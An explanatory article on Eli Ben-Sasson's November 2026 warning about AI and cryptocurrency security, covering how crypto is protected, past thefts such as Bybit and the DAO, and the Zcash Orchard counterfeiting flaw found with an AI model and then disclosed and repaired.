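# Eli Ben-Sasson's November 2026 warning that AI threatens cryptocurrency security

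## How cryptocurrency is protected and where it can fail

In November 2026, Eli Ben-Sasson warned on X that cyberattacks would not slow down while AI grew so powerful, and he called for stronger cryptography, according to *Qué riesgo corre la criptografía de tus cripto por la IA* (2026), an article from the Argentine business site iProUP. Ben-Sasson co-founded the cryptocurrency Zcash and is chief executive of the blockchain company StarkWare.

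Cryptography is the science of codes. "Crypto" here refers only to the cryptocurrency industry and its assets, which depend on cryptography more heavily than most things do. A cryptocurrency is money that exists only as entries in a shared ledger, called a blockchain. Instead of a bank keeping the ledger, thousands of computers each hold a copy, and their owners mostly do not know or trust one another. The network accepts a payment on mathematical evidence alone, without anyone checking the payer's identity.

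### One payment from start to finish

Suppose Bob wants to send Alice 1 ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network. He needs a wallet, which is the software, device or service that stores his keys and signs payments with them. The wallet first picks a random number as his private key. Anyone who knows this key can spend his coins. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer documentation, gives the key's length as 64 hexadecimal characters, or 256 bits. There are roughly 10^77 numbers of that length, so nobody will guess Bob's if the wallet chose it at random.

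The wallet uses the private key to compute a public key, which Bob can show to anyone. It does the arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everybody starts from the same published point, G. If Bob's private key is the number k, his public key is the point kG, meaning k copies of G added together. Shortcuts let a computer do this almost instantly. Nobody knows a practical way to get from kG back to k, and this protects coins on Bitcoin, Ethereum and most other blockchains. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) puts the time needed to derive a private key from a public one at longer than the age of the universe, unless quantum computing makes it faster.

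The wallet then shortens the public key into an address using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, compares the result to a digital fingerprint that changes completely if even the smallest detail of the input changes. Working back from a fingerprint to the data is infeasible, and so is finding two inputs with the same fingerprint. With a 256-bit fingerprint, finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts on average, which would have taken the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, about 36 trillion years. Ethereum hashes Bob's public key, keeps the last 20 bytes and puts "0x" in front to form his address, which works like an account number.

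When Bob pays Alice, his wallet writes a message containing both their addresses, the amount, the most he will spend on fees, and a counter that goes up by one with each payment so that nobody can submit the same payment twice. The wallet hashes this message and combines the hash with his private key to produce a digital signature. The signature proves that the holder of the key approved exactly this message, but does not reveal the key. Any computer that receives the payment can work out Bob's public key from the signature, hash it, and check whether it matches the address the money is leaving. Without that check, as *Ethereum accounts* points out, an outsider called Eve could broadcast a request to move 5 ETH from Alice's account to her own, and nobody could tell that Alice had not sent it.

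*Transactions*, from the same documentation, describes how a payment is recorded. The signed payment goes out to the whole network and joins a pool of waiting payments. A validator, a participant who has put up a deposit for the right to add to the ledger, then includes it in a block. In the documentation's example, Bob sends Alice 1 ETH and pays a fee of 0.0042 ETH, of which the validator keeps 0.00021 ETH and the network destroys the rest. Each block contains a hash of the block before it, so altering an old payment would change the hash of every later block. After a while the block becomes "finalized", after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it.

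Bob's wallet never held any coins. As *Ethereum accounts* puts it, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys." To steal crypto, a thief must therefore either get a valid signature made with someone's key or change the ledger in a way that doesn't need the victim's signature.

The second route exists because Bob can also send his ether to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules. Like Bob, it has an address, but it has no private key, so only its code determines what leaves the account. Developers have used smart contracts to build lending, trading and similar services, known as decentralized finance, or DeFi. In *AI won't crack the blockchain. It'll burn everything else* (2026), an opinion piece in Currency, business school professor Steven Boykey Sidley observes that the industry markets these contracts as mathematically precise,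 although fallible developers write them like any other program.

Bob's payment to Alice is public, including the amount. A network that hides amounts, such as Zcash, needs another way to ensure that people spend only what they have. Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Bob can prove that he has enough money for a payment without disclosing his balance. The proof system must never accept a false statement. An error that lets it do so is called a soundness flaw, and on a network with hidden balances it could let someone create coins from nothing without anyone seeing the total increase.

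### Four places where security can fail

News reports tend to call any large loss a hack, but the word covers at least four different kinds of event. AI might be good at causing some of them and useless for others.

The most obvious way to attack cryptocurrency is through people and their devices. Many wallets give their owner a recovery phrase, a list of ordinary words from which the wallet can rebuild the private keys. A thief who photographs the list or tricks the owner into revealing it can steal the funds without breaking any cryptography. Large organizations guard against a single careless employee by requiring several people to sign each transfer. The exchange Bybit did this but still lost about $1.5 billion on February 21, 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

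Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reconstructs the theft, mostly from the account of Andrew Fierman of the analytics firm Chainalysis. The attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which made the web interface that Bybit's signers used, and altered that interface. When Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from offline storage, their screens showed the legitimate transaction, but the request they were signing was malicious. They approved it without checking the full details on the hardware device that held their keys. Bybit also ran an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but the tampering happened on someone else's machine, before there was any withdrawal to inspect. Every signature was valid, and Currency concludes that the blockchain worked while the software and human approvals around it failed, which seems right.

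Attackers appear to be moving toward this kind of theft. The US standards agency NIST (2026) reported in a briefing for a blockchain workshop that attackers were increasingly targeting people and working routines, with more compromises of personal wallets and larger losses at centralized services.

Software can also fail when everyone uses it correctly, because of an error in a wallet, a smart contract or a proof system. The classic example is the DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ETH from it, worth over $1 billion at the prices used in *Smart contract security*, a guide for Ethereum developers. Under certain conditions the contract's own rules paid out more than they should have, so the attacker could take the ETH without forging anything or stealing keys.

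About two days after the theft, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin published *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016), which listed every major contract bug up to then and was compiled with the community's help. It put the DAO under "re-entrancy", where one contract calls a second, which calls the first again before the first call has finished. Two other contracts, Rubixi and FirePonzi, failed because of naming mix-ups, and a casino left the data behind its random numbers public. These are ordinary programming mistakes, but the code that contained them directly controlled money.

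A key can be weak from the moment it is created. Bob's 10^77 possibilities protect him only if his wallet could have picked any of them, and some wallets could not. In 2023 the security firm Distrust traced some mysterious thefts to Libbitcoin Explorer, a widely used tool for creating wallets. Distrust's *Milk Sad Disclosure* explains that one of the tool's commands used a random number generator started with only 32 bits of the system clock. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible starting points, few enough for a computer to try them all. Unchained's *Milk Sad issue results in 900000 stolen from crypto wallets* reports that the investigation began when two people learned that their bitcoin had disappeared in the same minute. Thieves stole about $900,000 through the flaw, which is called Milk Sad after the first two words of a recovery phrase it produced.

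The tool's developers would object to classing this as a software error. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39910* (2023), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue of flaws, notes their position that the documentation had advised against the command, and adds that others disagree. Weak keys differ from other bugs because updating the software doesn't fix them. Even a flawless wallet will go on signing with a weak key, so the owner has to move the coins to a new key before somebody else does. Badly chosen parameters, the fixed numbers that a signature scheme or proof system starts from, pose a similar problem because sound code can run on them for years without any sign of trouble.

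The mathematics itself could also fail. Nobody has proved that recovering k from kG is hard. Cryptographers believe it is because many able people have tried and failed, but such beliefs have sometimes been wrong. In July 2022, NIST was still considering four candidates for a standard, including SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium showed how to recover SIKE's secret keys in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The designers had to abandon the scheme because there was no bug to fix. No major cryptocurrency relied on SIKE, so nobody lost coins.

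In late 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had found a theoretical attack on the puzzles behind a newer family of quantum-resistant schemes, which are built on regular grids of points called lattices. Ben-Sasson said the attack does not apply to "the current puzzles." It would also need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

### Why theft is hard to undo

A bank controls its own ledger, so if a thief empties an account, the bank can often freeze or reverse the transfer, and in many cases the law requires it to refund the customer. Communications of the ACM notes that crypto lacks US deposit insurance, but that insurance covers bank failures and would not pay for a theft. The more important difference is that nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain once it is final. A thief who holds Bob's private key can produce signatures that no computer could tell from Bob's own.

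Anyone could watch the money stolen from Bybit move, for example. The FBI published a list of the addresses involved and asked exchanges and other services to block transactions from them, while the thieves spread the funds over thousands more. Andrew Lokenauth, a finance writer quoted in Communications of the ACM, said investigators had recovered or frozen $40 million, less than 3 percent of the total.

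The main exception is the DAO theft. Afterward, most of the Ethereum community agreed to accept a block containing an irregular change, which moved the DAO's funds into a recovery contract so that investors could withdraw their money. Those who objected kept the old ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, according to Cloudflare's *Kill switches*. A theft can therefore be reversed if most of the network agrees to change the ledger, but the network may split in two.

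Contracts are harder to defend because their code is public. The compiled code is stored on the public ledger, and many developers also publish the readable version so that users can see what they are trusting with their money. Researchers read it and report bugs for a reward, but thieves can read it too, and a thief who finds an error can exploit it without first breaking into a system.

The error may also be impossible to fix in place, because nobody can change a contract's code on Ethereum after deployment. *Smart contract security* explains that developers get around this by splitting the program into two contracts. The first keeps the balances and forwards every request to the second, which holds the rules. To upgrade the program, developers point the first contract at a replacement for the second. Some contracts also have an emergency stop. Both mechanisms help, but upgrades often need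 several people's approval, which takes time during an attack, and users must trust whoever controls these mechanisms. That control is also a target for attackers, as when Bybit's signers unknowingly approved a malicious contract update.

### Broken code and broken mathematics

Attackers can exploit a cryptocurrency's code without breaking the mathematics it relies on, but a break in the mathematics defeats even perfect code. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that attackers can often get around even perfect cryptography through the systems that run it. Thefts of this kind can be enormous, but the damage is limited. The DAO's bug let an attacker drain funds from the DAO but did not affect Bob's own account. After such a theft, someone repairs or abandons the program, the victims make new keys if they need them, and the same signature scheme stays in use.

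A break in the mathematics would not be limited in this way. If someone found a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, they could steal from every account whose public key had appeared on the ledger, however careful its owner. The forged signatures would pass every check the network applies, and an auditor going through the software line by line would find nothing wrong. Even formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification, would not help, because the specification assumes that the signature scheme is secure. The only remedy would be for every wallet and network to adopt a different scheme and for each owner to move their coins to it. NIST already wants blockchains to plan such a migration because of quantum computers.

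Warnings about AI and crypto can easily mix these two dangers. iProUP's article opens by claiming that AI could break the cryptography behind cryptocurrencies before quantum computers do, but later places the weak point less in the mathematics than in programming errors, badly configured parameters and faulty random numbers. Any of these can cost people their savings while elliptic curves remain as strong as ever, so even a large wave of AI-assisted thefts through bad code would be weak evidence that AI was getting closer to computing k from kG.

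## What Ben-Sasson said in November 2026

In his post on X, Ben-Sasson moves from cyberattacks to cryptography within a few sentences. iProUP published its article about the post on the morning of November 11, 2026, so he posted it that day or earlier. iProUP quotes him in Spanish, so the English here is a translation of a translation and probably differs in places from what he typed.

iProUP quotes one sentence directly. In it Ben-Sasson wrote that "this rapid rise in cyberattacks" would not slow down, "not with an AI that is becoming so powerful." iProUP paraphrases the rest. He reminded readers that crypto keys, life online and any application that stores something important all depend on cryptography. He then called for stronger cryptographic standards, with a focus on hash-based methods such as ZK-STARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that he co-invented and that StarkWare uses.

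The warning covers far more than crypto, since bank websites and hospital records also depend on cryptography. Ben-Sasson offers little evidence in the parts that iProUP reproduces. He doesn't say how many attacks there have been or by what date anything would fail, and he assumes his readers already know about the rise.

### Cyberattacks or broken codes

His warning could mean that AI has become a powerful tool for cyberattacks and now belongs beside quantum computers on the list of dangers to crypto. It could also mean, more strongly, that AI may break the cryptography itself, and may do so before quantum computers can.

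iProUP put the stronger message in its opening line and attributed it to Ben-Sasson, but without quotation marks. In the next sentence it attributed something more modest to him, again in paraphrase: current models can already speed up the search for flaws in the systems that protect wallets. Someone who read only the opening would come away expecting AI to compute private keys, while someone who read one sentence further might expect it to find bugs.

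The sentence that iProUP quotes supports the milder message. A cyberattack is any attempt to break into a computer system or misuse it, and most attackers never try to break the underlying mathematics. The sentence would be true even if AI only helped criminals write convincing emails and find programming errors. It also doesn't compare AI with quantum computers, so the claim about which threat will arrive first comes only from iProUP's paraphrase.

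His recommendation complicates this reading, because a new signature scheme would not stop fraudulent emails. If Ben-Sasson thinks AI calls for stronger cryptographic standards, he presumably thinks it threatens the cryptography as well as the software around it, and he has said so elsewhere. It is less clear whether he also expects AI to break the cryptography before quantum computers do. iProUP reports that he does, but his essay of December 4 makes no such prediction. In it he called Anthropic's theoretical attack on lattices "one step on a very long journey" and wrote that there was no immediate threat. He also called it urgent to prepare for quantum computers, and welcomed a warning from the US National Security Agency as high-profile attention to something he had been saying for months.

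In Blockworks' *Can blockchains save the internet?*, from about the end of August 2026, newsletter writer Byron Gilliam makes a serious argument for worrying about AI before quantum computing. Gilliam points out that quantum computing depends mostly on hardware, which improves slowly and in public, so people should have ample warning. An AI system might instead make a conceptual leap that seems to come from nowhere. As evidence, Gilliam cites an OpenAI model that disproved a famous Paul Erdős conjecture in May, overturning 80 years of assumptions, and a group of Claude agents that made advances in number theory over a weekend in August.

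Gilliam's main example is factoring, which means finding the primes that multiply to make a large number. Much of the internet's security depends on factoring being slow. Gilliam found no sign that AI was about to speed it up, and noted that some mathematicians doubted it would happen soon. The argument is about how much warning people would get. An AI breakthrough could be the more sudden of the two even if it came second, or it might never come.

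### His career and his company

iProUP calls Ben-Sasson the creator of Zcash in its headline, a co-founder in its first paragraph and a co-author of Zerocash further down. The last is the most exact. Zerocash is a design that seven researchers published in 2014 for a currency whose payments hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. Zcash put that design into practice when it launched in 2016.

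Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn is usually called the founder of Zcash, as he is in The Star's *Crypto token’s wipeout shows scale of AI-hacking threat* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story that describes Ben-Sasson as someone who helped create the currency. Calling Ben-Sasson a "co-founder" is fair if it means he was one of the scientists behind Zcash. That background gives him authority on how such systems work, but the title doesn't mean that he runs Zcash or speaks for it.

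Ben-Sasson co-founded StarkWare. He says he has spent nearly three decades in "one of the more obscure corners of mathematics," much of it on hash functions. Blockworks dates the invention of STARKs to 2018. StarkWare has used them to build Starknet, a "layer-two" blockchain, meaning it processes transactions itself but relies on another blockchain, Ethereum, for its final security. He also co-wrote the 2026 book *Zero Knowledge, Infinite Trust*.

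Ben-Sasson, who wants hash-based standards, runs StarkWare, which sells hash-based technology. If governments and blockchains took his advice, StarkWare would probably gain customers and Starknet would look like it had prepared early. Gilliam writes that Ben-Sasson "of course" thinks Starknet is the best place for such proofs. StarkWare would not profit from everyone who followed his advice, because STARKs also work outside Starknet and the company publishes open-source research for other blockchains. One of its researchers has written a paper on protecting Bitcoin from quantum computers.

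None of this makes the argument wrong. A mathematician who had already concluded that hash functions were the safest foundation might well start a company to build on them. Other people can also check the mathematics. NIST, which has no products to sell, approved a hash-based signature scheme in 2024.

Ben-Sasson's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt his choice of problem. People who sell a product tend to notice the dangers it addresses. A maker of hardware wallets who saw the same rise in cyberattacks would probably have recommended hardware wallets. In the Bybit theft, the exchange's staff approved a malicious request with genuine keys. Signatures from a hash-based scheme would have been just as valid, and the money would still have been stolen.

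Ben-Sasson sometimes says things that don't suit him commercially. He told Bloomberg that Zcash, the project that made him known outside mathematics, had been lucky. In December, he could have used the news about lattices to attack the main rival to hash-based cryptography, but he wrote that he was not suggesting the world should abandon lattices overnight.

### From quantum computers to AI

Ben-Sasson was recommending hash-based cryptography before AI became his reason for it. In early 2026, he was warning about quantum computers. Ynetnews' *Crypto's doomsday* reports that he compared the crypto market to passengers celebrating aboard the Titanic with an iceberg ahead, the iceberg being a quantum computer powerful enough to break elliptic-curve cryptography. He urged the industry to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which can withstand such machines, and said Bitcoin would probably need a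 hard fork. A hard fork is a rule change that older software cannot follow, so the network splits in two unless nearly everyone upgrades. The article reports no comments from him about AI.

By June, a researcher using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had found a serious flaw in Zcash. According to The Star, Ben-Sasson had worried about human adversaries when he helped create the currency and had not expected a machine to expose an error that experts had missed for years. "There will be more exploits," he told Bloomberg, adding that in some cases "the bad guys will find the bugs first." He was warning that criminals would use AI to find software bugs, which Zcash had escaped only because a well-meaning researcher found its flaw first.

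By the end of the summer, Ben-Sasson was talking about mathematics, telling Gilliam, "The point of hash functions is that they have no structure." The reasoning is that AI systems, like quantum computers, attack a code through regularities in its mathematics, so the safest code is one without regularities. Blockworks presents hash-based proofs as a possible last line of defense if AI breaks cryptography based on factoring, elliptic curves and lattices.

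In the November post, Ben-Sasson draws on both of these later warnings. What he says about rising cyberattacks resembles what he told Bloomberg, while the remedy he proposes is closer to what he told Gilliam. That may be why iProUP found two messages in the post.

Since then he has made a claim much closer to iProUP's opening line. On December 7, EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* reported him as saying that an AI research group may have found a way to weaken elliptic-curve cryptography. He estimated that the attack would take roughly n^1/3 steps. If n is the number of possible private keys, about 2^256, that is around 2^85 steps. The best published method for ordinary computers needs roughly the square root of n, or 2^128 steps, about 7 trillion times as many. A large quantum computer could use far fewer steps than either,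 with a method known since 1994, so the claim matters only if the attack runs on ordinary computers.

If the claim is true, AI would have broken the mathematics that protects wallets before quantum computers did. But nobody has published such an algorithm, and EconoTimes calls the claim unconfirmed. Ben-Sasson said the work might become public within a month. Until it does, his warning is a second-hand report from someone with a stake in the answer. It deserves attention but is weak evidence.

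### The argument step by step

A post on X leaves out a lot. With the missing steps filled in, largely from his other statements, the argument runs as follows:

1. Cyberattacks are rising fast.
2. AI is helping to drive the rise, and more powerful AI will drive it further.
3. Crypto, like most of life online, depends on cryptography.
4. AI endangers the cryptography now in use.
5. Hash-based cryptography would resist AI better.
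6. Therefore standards should become stronger, with hash-based methods in front.

The conclusion depends on the claim that AI endangers cryptography. iProUP attributes that claim to Ben-Sasson, but the sentence it quotes from him does not contain it. Without it, he has shown only that attacks are increasing and that cryptography is important, which could both be true even if the cryptography remained sound.

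Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, in a passage posted on June 2, that "AI isn't advancing cryptography, but it's changing cybersecurity." He said AI has a superhuman ability to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits, which are working attacks on them. He expected a similar ability to write repairs and thought it unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain the advantage. On that view, someone could accept Ben-Sasson's claims about cyberattacks without seeing any reason to replace signature schemes.

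The first half of Schneier's sentence was soon out of date. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, describes a method Anthropic had released by late July for recovering keys in HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme. So by November Ben-Sasson had some public evidence that AI could do real damage to cryptographic mathematics. However, HAWK was not a standard, and it relies on lattices, whereas the wallets he was warning about mostly rely on elliptic curves. This evidence also has nothing to do with the number of cyberattacks. Whether the world should replace its signature schemes depends on whether AI can break them, not on how many thefts occur.

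Ben-Sasson might answer that the Zcash flaw connects the two. A researcher used AI to find the flaw, an error in the software that carries out the cryptography, which would have let an attacker counterfeit unlimited coins. This shows that AI can find weaknesses in cryptographic systems through their code. But it only weakly supports his remedy, because programmers can make mistakes in a hash-based proof system too. Catching such mistakes requires better checking of the code, whichever mathematics it uses.

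He argues that hash functions resist AI better because they have less structure, a case he made most fully in December. The points of a lattice form patterns, he wrote, and "AI is exceptionally good at spotting patterns." Hash-based cryptography is "less patterned, and therefore more resistant to AI." This is more careful than his remark to Gilliam that hash functions have no structure at all, which Gilliam took as shorthand for no structure anyone can detect. It is still too quick, because the designers of a lattice scheme put the pattern there and published it. An attacker lacks a fast way to exploit the pattern, and finding one means inventing new mathematics, which is a different skill from noticing regularities in data. AI has also become good at inventing mathematics, so his conclusion may well be right, but the reason would be that structured problems give a mathematician, human or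 machine, more to work with.

He had also softened his proposed remedy by then. iProUP reports that in November he wanted the focus on hash-based methods. In December he wrote that the choice between hashes and lattices was not binary and that he favored diversity, which he equated with the ability to switch algorithms without rebuilding whole systems. These are separate goals, since a network could use several kinds of mathematics that are all hard to replace, or only one that it could replace within a week. Switching quickly would help whichever scheme failed, including a hash-based one, so it would be useful even if he is wrong about which mathematics AI will break.

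## The Zcash flaw found with AI in May 2026

Ben-Sasson was talking about a flaw in Zcash when he told Bloomberg to expect more exploits. Taylor Hornby, a security engineer, had found the flaw on May 29, 2026, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker could have used it to create any number of Zcash coins without anyone seeing them appear.

Zcash owners can keep their coins, called ZEC, at public addresses much like Bitcoin's or in one of several "shielded pools", where zero-knowledge proofs hide who pays whom and how much. The flaw was in Orchard, the main shielded pool since May 2022. Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* reports that Orchard held about 4.5 million ZEC at the time, or 27 percent of the supply.

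### Six days from discovery to disclosure

Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, hired Hornby in April to look for flaws before criminals found them. He knew the system well from working as a security engineer at the Electric Coin Company, which originally developed Zcash. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026), he used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to examine the rules that Orchard's proofs must satisfy, and found the flaw on May 29, the day after the model's release. He also wrote, with the model's help, a complete exploit that produced unlimited counterfeit ZEC on a private test network. On the real network, it would have put the counterfeit coins in his own wallet.

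At 11:53 p.m. that Friday, Hornby reported the flaw to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers maintain much of the code. Three engineers confirmed it within hours, according to ZODL's timeline on the Zcash forum, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*. They could not fix it alone because every computer on the network applies the rules for valid payments. Both the miners, who add blocks to Zcash's ledger, and the exchanges had to install new software.

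Publishing a repair was also risky because Zcash's code is public, and anyone who compared the new version with the old one could have worked out the flaw while much of the network was still exposed. ZODL therefore first released a version that switched off Orchard payments altogether, which revealed little about the flaw. The first attempt to activate it, at 10 p.m. on Monday, June 1, failed, and a second patch took effect about two hours later. With Orchard frozen, the developers could safely release the actual fix, which the network adopted at 12:05 a.m. on Wednesday, June 3, though some reports give June 1 or 2. Orchard was out of action for about a day. Some users complained on the forum that they still couldn't send coins afterward because their wallet makers had not yet updated their software.

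Shielded Labs published the full story on Thursday, June 4, and the price of ZEC fell sharply. The Block reported the drop as 31 percent in *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*. Security Affairs (2026) put it at 43 percent, with a low of $250. Figures from Galaxy Research, part of the investment firm Galaxy Digital, imply a price of about $465 in late July, nearly double that low. Nobody has shown that anyone lost coins to the flaw itself, so those who sold at the low may have been hurt most.

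### How a checker can pass a false account

A soundness flaw like the one Hornby found lets a false statement pass a check. It is like a clerk checking expense claims against a list of rules that is missing one. The list requires a signature, a trip within the year, and items that add up to the total, but it doesn't require every item to match a receipt. Honest employees don't notice the omission because their claims match their receipts anyway. A dishonest employee can make up the amounts, and the clerk will approve the claim because it meets every rule on the list.

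A zero-knowledge proof system has a list of rules like this, called a circuit. Anyone making a private payment has to prove that its hidden details obey every rule. Orchard's circuit lacked a necessary rule. The error was in the code, and the underlying elliptic curves worked correctly.

Wilcox and colleagues say the flaw escaped years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers, but they don't explain how. Part of the reason is probably that a soundness flaw, in this case a missing rule, doesn't affect honest users, so they never see the crashes or wrong answers that eventually expose an ordinary bug. Four years of genuine payments would have gone through correctly, and so would any test that only checked whether valid payments work. To catch the error, a reviewer had to notice that one rule was missing from a large set.

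The security firm zkSecurity began reviewing the repaired code on June 8. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) notes that code of this kind can hide omissions. Two consultants spent a week on the audit, looking mainly for missing rules, and finished with high confidence in the code, though earlier reviewers had presumably been confident too.

Looking for omissions means checking each value in a circuit to see whether some rule determines it. The work is tedious and easy to do badly when tired, which may be one reason language models are useful for it.

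### The model's part and Hornby's

Hornby did a good deal of the work in finding the Zcash flaw with AI. He chose the target, and Wilcox and colleagues call his search "a highly targeted review of the Orchard circuit." He had also built his own harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and collects the results, and written the prompts for it. They call him one of the most skilled people in the world at this, but Hornby is one of the three authors, so the praise carries slightly less weight.

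The model helped to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The announcement doesn't say whether Hornby or the model first identified the missing rule, and refers readers to his work log. It does show that Hornby and the model found a critical flaw within about a day of his starting to use it. This followed weeks of preparation, as Hornby had been working on Zcash since April and could plug the new model, Opus 4.8, into tools he already had.

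Another audit gives some idea of how much the new model mattered. The security firm Least Authority (2026) spent seven weeks examining Zcash with the previous generation of models, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Its interim reports covered the Orchard code and included the most serious findings. They evidently did not include this flaw, since ZODL would otherwise have begun its emergency response sooner. Least Authority sent its final reports on May 29, the day Hornby discovered the flaw.

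So Opus 4.8 may have been able to detect something its predecessor could not. But Hornby may also have succeeded because he focused on one circuit with his own tools, while Least Authority was also covering several other large codebases. Only rerunning Hornby's set-up with the older model would distinguish between the two explanations.

These audits also require human work. Least Authority spent two weeks building its first set of tools, another two or three collecting leads from the models, and three more sorting those leads and writing the reports.

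Zcash's developers were using AI for repairs before Hornby's discovery. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (2026) describes earlier flaws, including one in Orchard that could crash software on the network, which Shielded Labs reported to the Zcash Foundation on April 6. Claude Opus 4.6 helped with parts of the analysis and repair, with "thorough human review."

### Whether anyone had used it already

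Anyone can add up all the coins on Bitcoin and compare the total with what should exist, but this is impossible inside Orchard because the amounts are hidden. A counterfeit coin there would have come with a proof that the network accepted, so it would have looked like a real one. Wilcox and colleagues say that cryptography alone cannot settle whether anyone used the flaw before June.

Zcash has a way to limit the damage. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains that whenever coins move between pools, the amount becomes public, though the sender and recipient stay private. The network keeps a running balance for each pool and prevents any pool from releasing more ZEC than has entered it.

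Suppose users have put 100 ZEC into a pool and a counterfeiter creates another 50 inside it. The owners believe they hold 150 together, but the network will let only 100 out. The supply outside the pool can't grow, and Zcash's overall limit of 21 million coins holds.

Honest owners can still lose coins, however. If the counterfeiter withdraws 50 ZEC early, the honest owners of 100 will find only 50 left. ZODL is too optimistic in saying that genuine coins will get through and illegitimate ones will be stranded, because the turnstile counts coins without distinguishing real ones from fakes. Galaxy Research correctly says that any shortfall would land on "whoever leaves last." A commenter under the Shielded Labs announcement similarly pointed out that a fast enough thief could get the fake coins out before the real ones.

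The turnstile is also a weak test of whether anyone counterfeited coins before the repair. ZODL reported afterward that it had found no sign of unauthorized coins, but the turnstile blocks a withdrawal only when a pool's public balance runs out. With about 4.5 million ZEC in Orchard, a counterfeiter could have withdrawn 100,000 without coming close to emptying the pool.

Wilcox and colleagues still think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw before Hornby found it. They note that experts had missed it for years, and that Hornby is unusually skilled, had the latest AI tools and was deliberately trying to find flaws before attackers did. They also note that the network closed the flaw within days of his discovery.

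Hornby's speed and the quick repair are good reasons to think that nobody else with Opus 4.8 found the flaw in time to exploit it. They are much weaker evidence about the four years before that model existed. For those years, the argument that nobody exploited the flaw depends on how few people could have found it. The experts' long silence is only moderate evidence, because a thief who found the flaw would have kept silent too. The developers are probably right. They also told users not to rely on their assessment "or anyone else's", which is unusually frank for people with so much at stake.

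Their longer-term fix was to replace Orchard. On July 28, the network opened a new pool called Ironwood, which uses the corrected circuit, and closed Orchard to deposits and internal payments. Until then, counterfeit coins could have changed hands inside Orchard without passing through the turnstile. Orchard coins can now only be withdrawn, and total withdrawals can't exceed what legitimately went in. Ironwood's developers also used formal verification. A computer-checked proof that a circuit rejects every counterfeit should fail if the circuit lacks a rule it needs.

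Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* reports Zooko Wilcox's view that the upgrade was meant mainly to let users check for themselves that the coins in circulation stay within the limit, rather than to show whether counterfeiting had happened.

Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC, worth some $1.7 billion, when it closed, and owners moved roughly 11 percent of this to Ironwood within two days. Galaxy Research points out that moving early protects owners against a shortfall but gives them less privacy, because fewer people are using the new pool.

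Galaxy also suggests that Orchard emptying without any sign of excess coins would prove that nobody ever used the flaw. That test will probably never happen. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* explains that some owners have lost their keys, so their coins can never leave. If 50,000 genuine ZEC are stuck, 50,000 counterfeit ZEC could have left in their place undetected. A balance of exactly zero would be suspicious, because it would mean that counterfeit coins had left in place of the lost ones.

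### The counterfeiting flaw of 2018

Zcash had an earlier flaw that would also have allowed unlimited counterfeiting. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company then developing Zcash, found it without AI on March 1, 2018. It affected Sprout, the shielded pool that Zcash launched with in 2016.

Gabizon's flaw was in the proof construction itself, which came from a 2014 paper by Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza. A system of this type needs a one-time set-up that produces public numbers for everyone to use. The paper's procedure produced extra numbers that should not have been made public, and someone who had them could make a false proof pass. Programmers who followed the published design perfectly would still have built the error into Sprout, whereas the Orchard flaw arose because programmers left a rule out of a sound design. Ben-Sasson therefore has closer experience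 of soundness flaws than his comments about Orchard might suggest.

The company told very few people. It was already planning an upgrade called Sapling, which replaced the proof system, so it could remove the flaw on October 28, 2018 without drawing attention to it. It disclosed the flaw on February 5, 2019, and said it had found no evidence of counterfeiting. As with Orchard, it argued that very few people had the skill to find such a flaw. Sprout still contains funds, although newer pools have replaced it.

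Gabizon's discovery shows that people can find these flaws without AI, although it came about four years after the paper was published. Hornby found the Orchard flaw four years after Orchard launched. Nobody can say whether someone working without AI would have found it a year later, or ever.

Zcash's developers took almost eight months to repair the 2018 flaw and four days to repair the one in Orchard. Keeping the 2018 flaw secret for months made some sense because only a handful of people could have repeated Gabizon's work. The same delay would have been reckless in June 2026, when anyone with a similar model might have found the Orchard flaw the following week.

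### A danger exposed and a danger removed

Unchained reports that Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, reacted to the flaw's discovery by selling all his ZEC, while Mert Mumtaz, who runs the blockchain company Helius, called the discovery good news.

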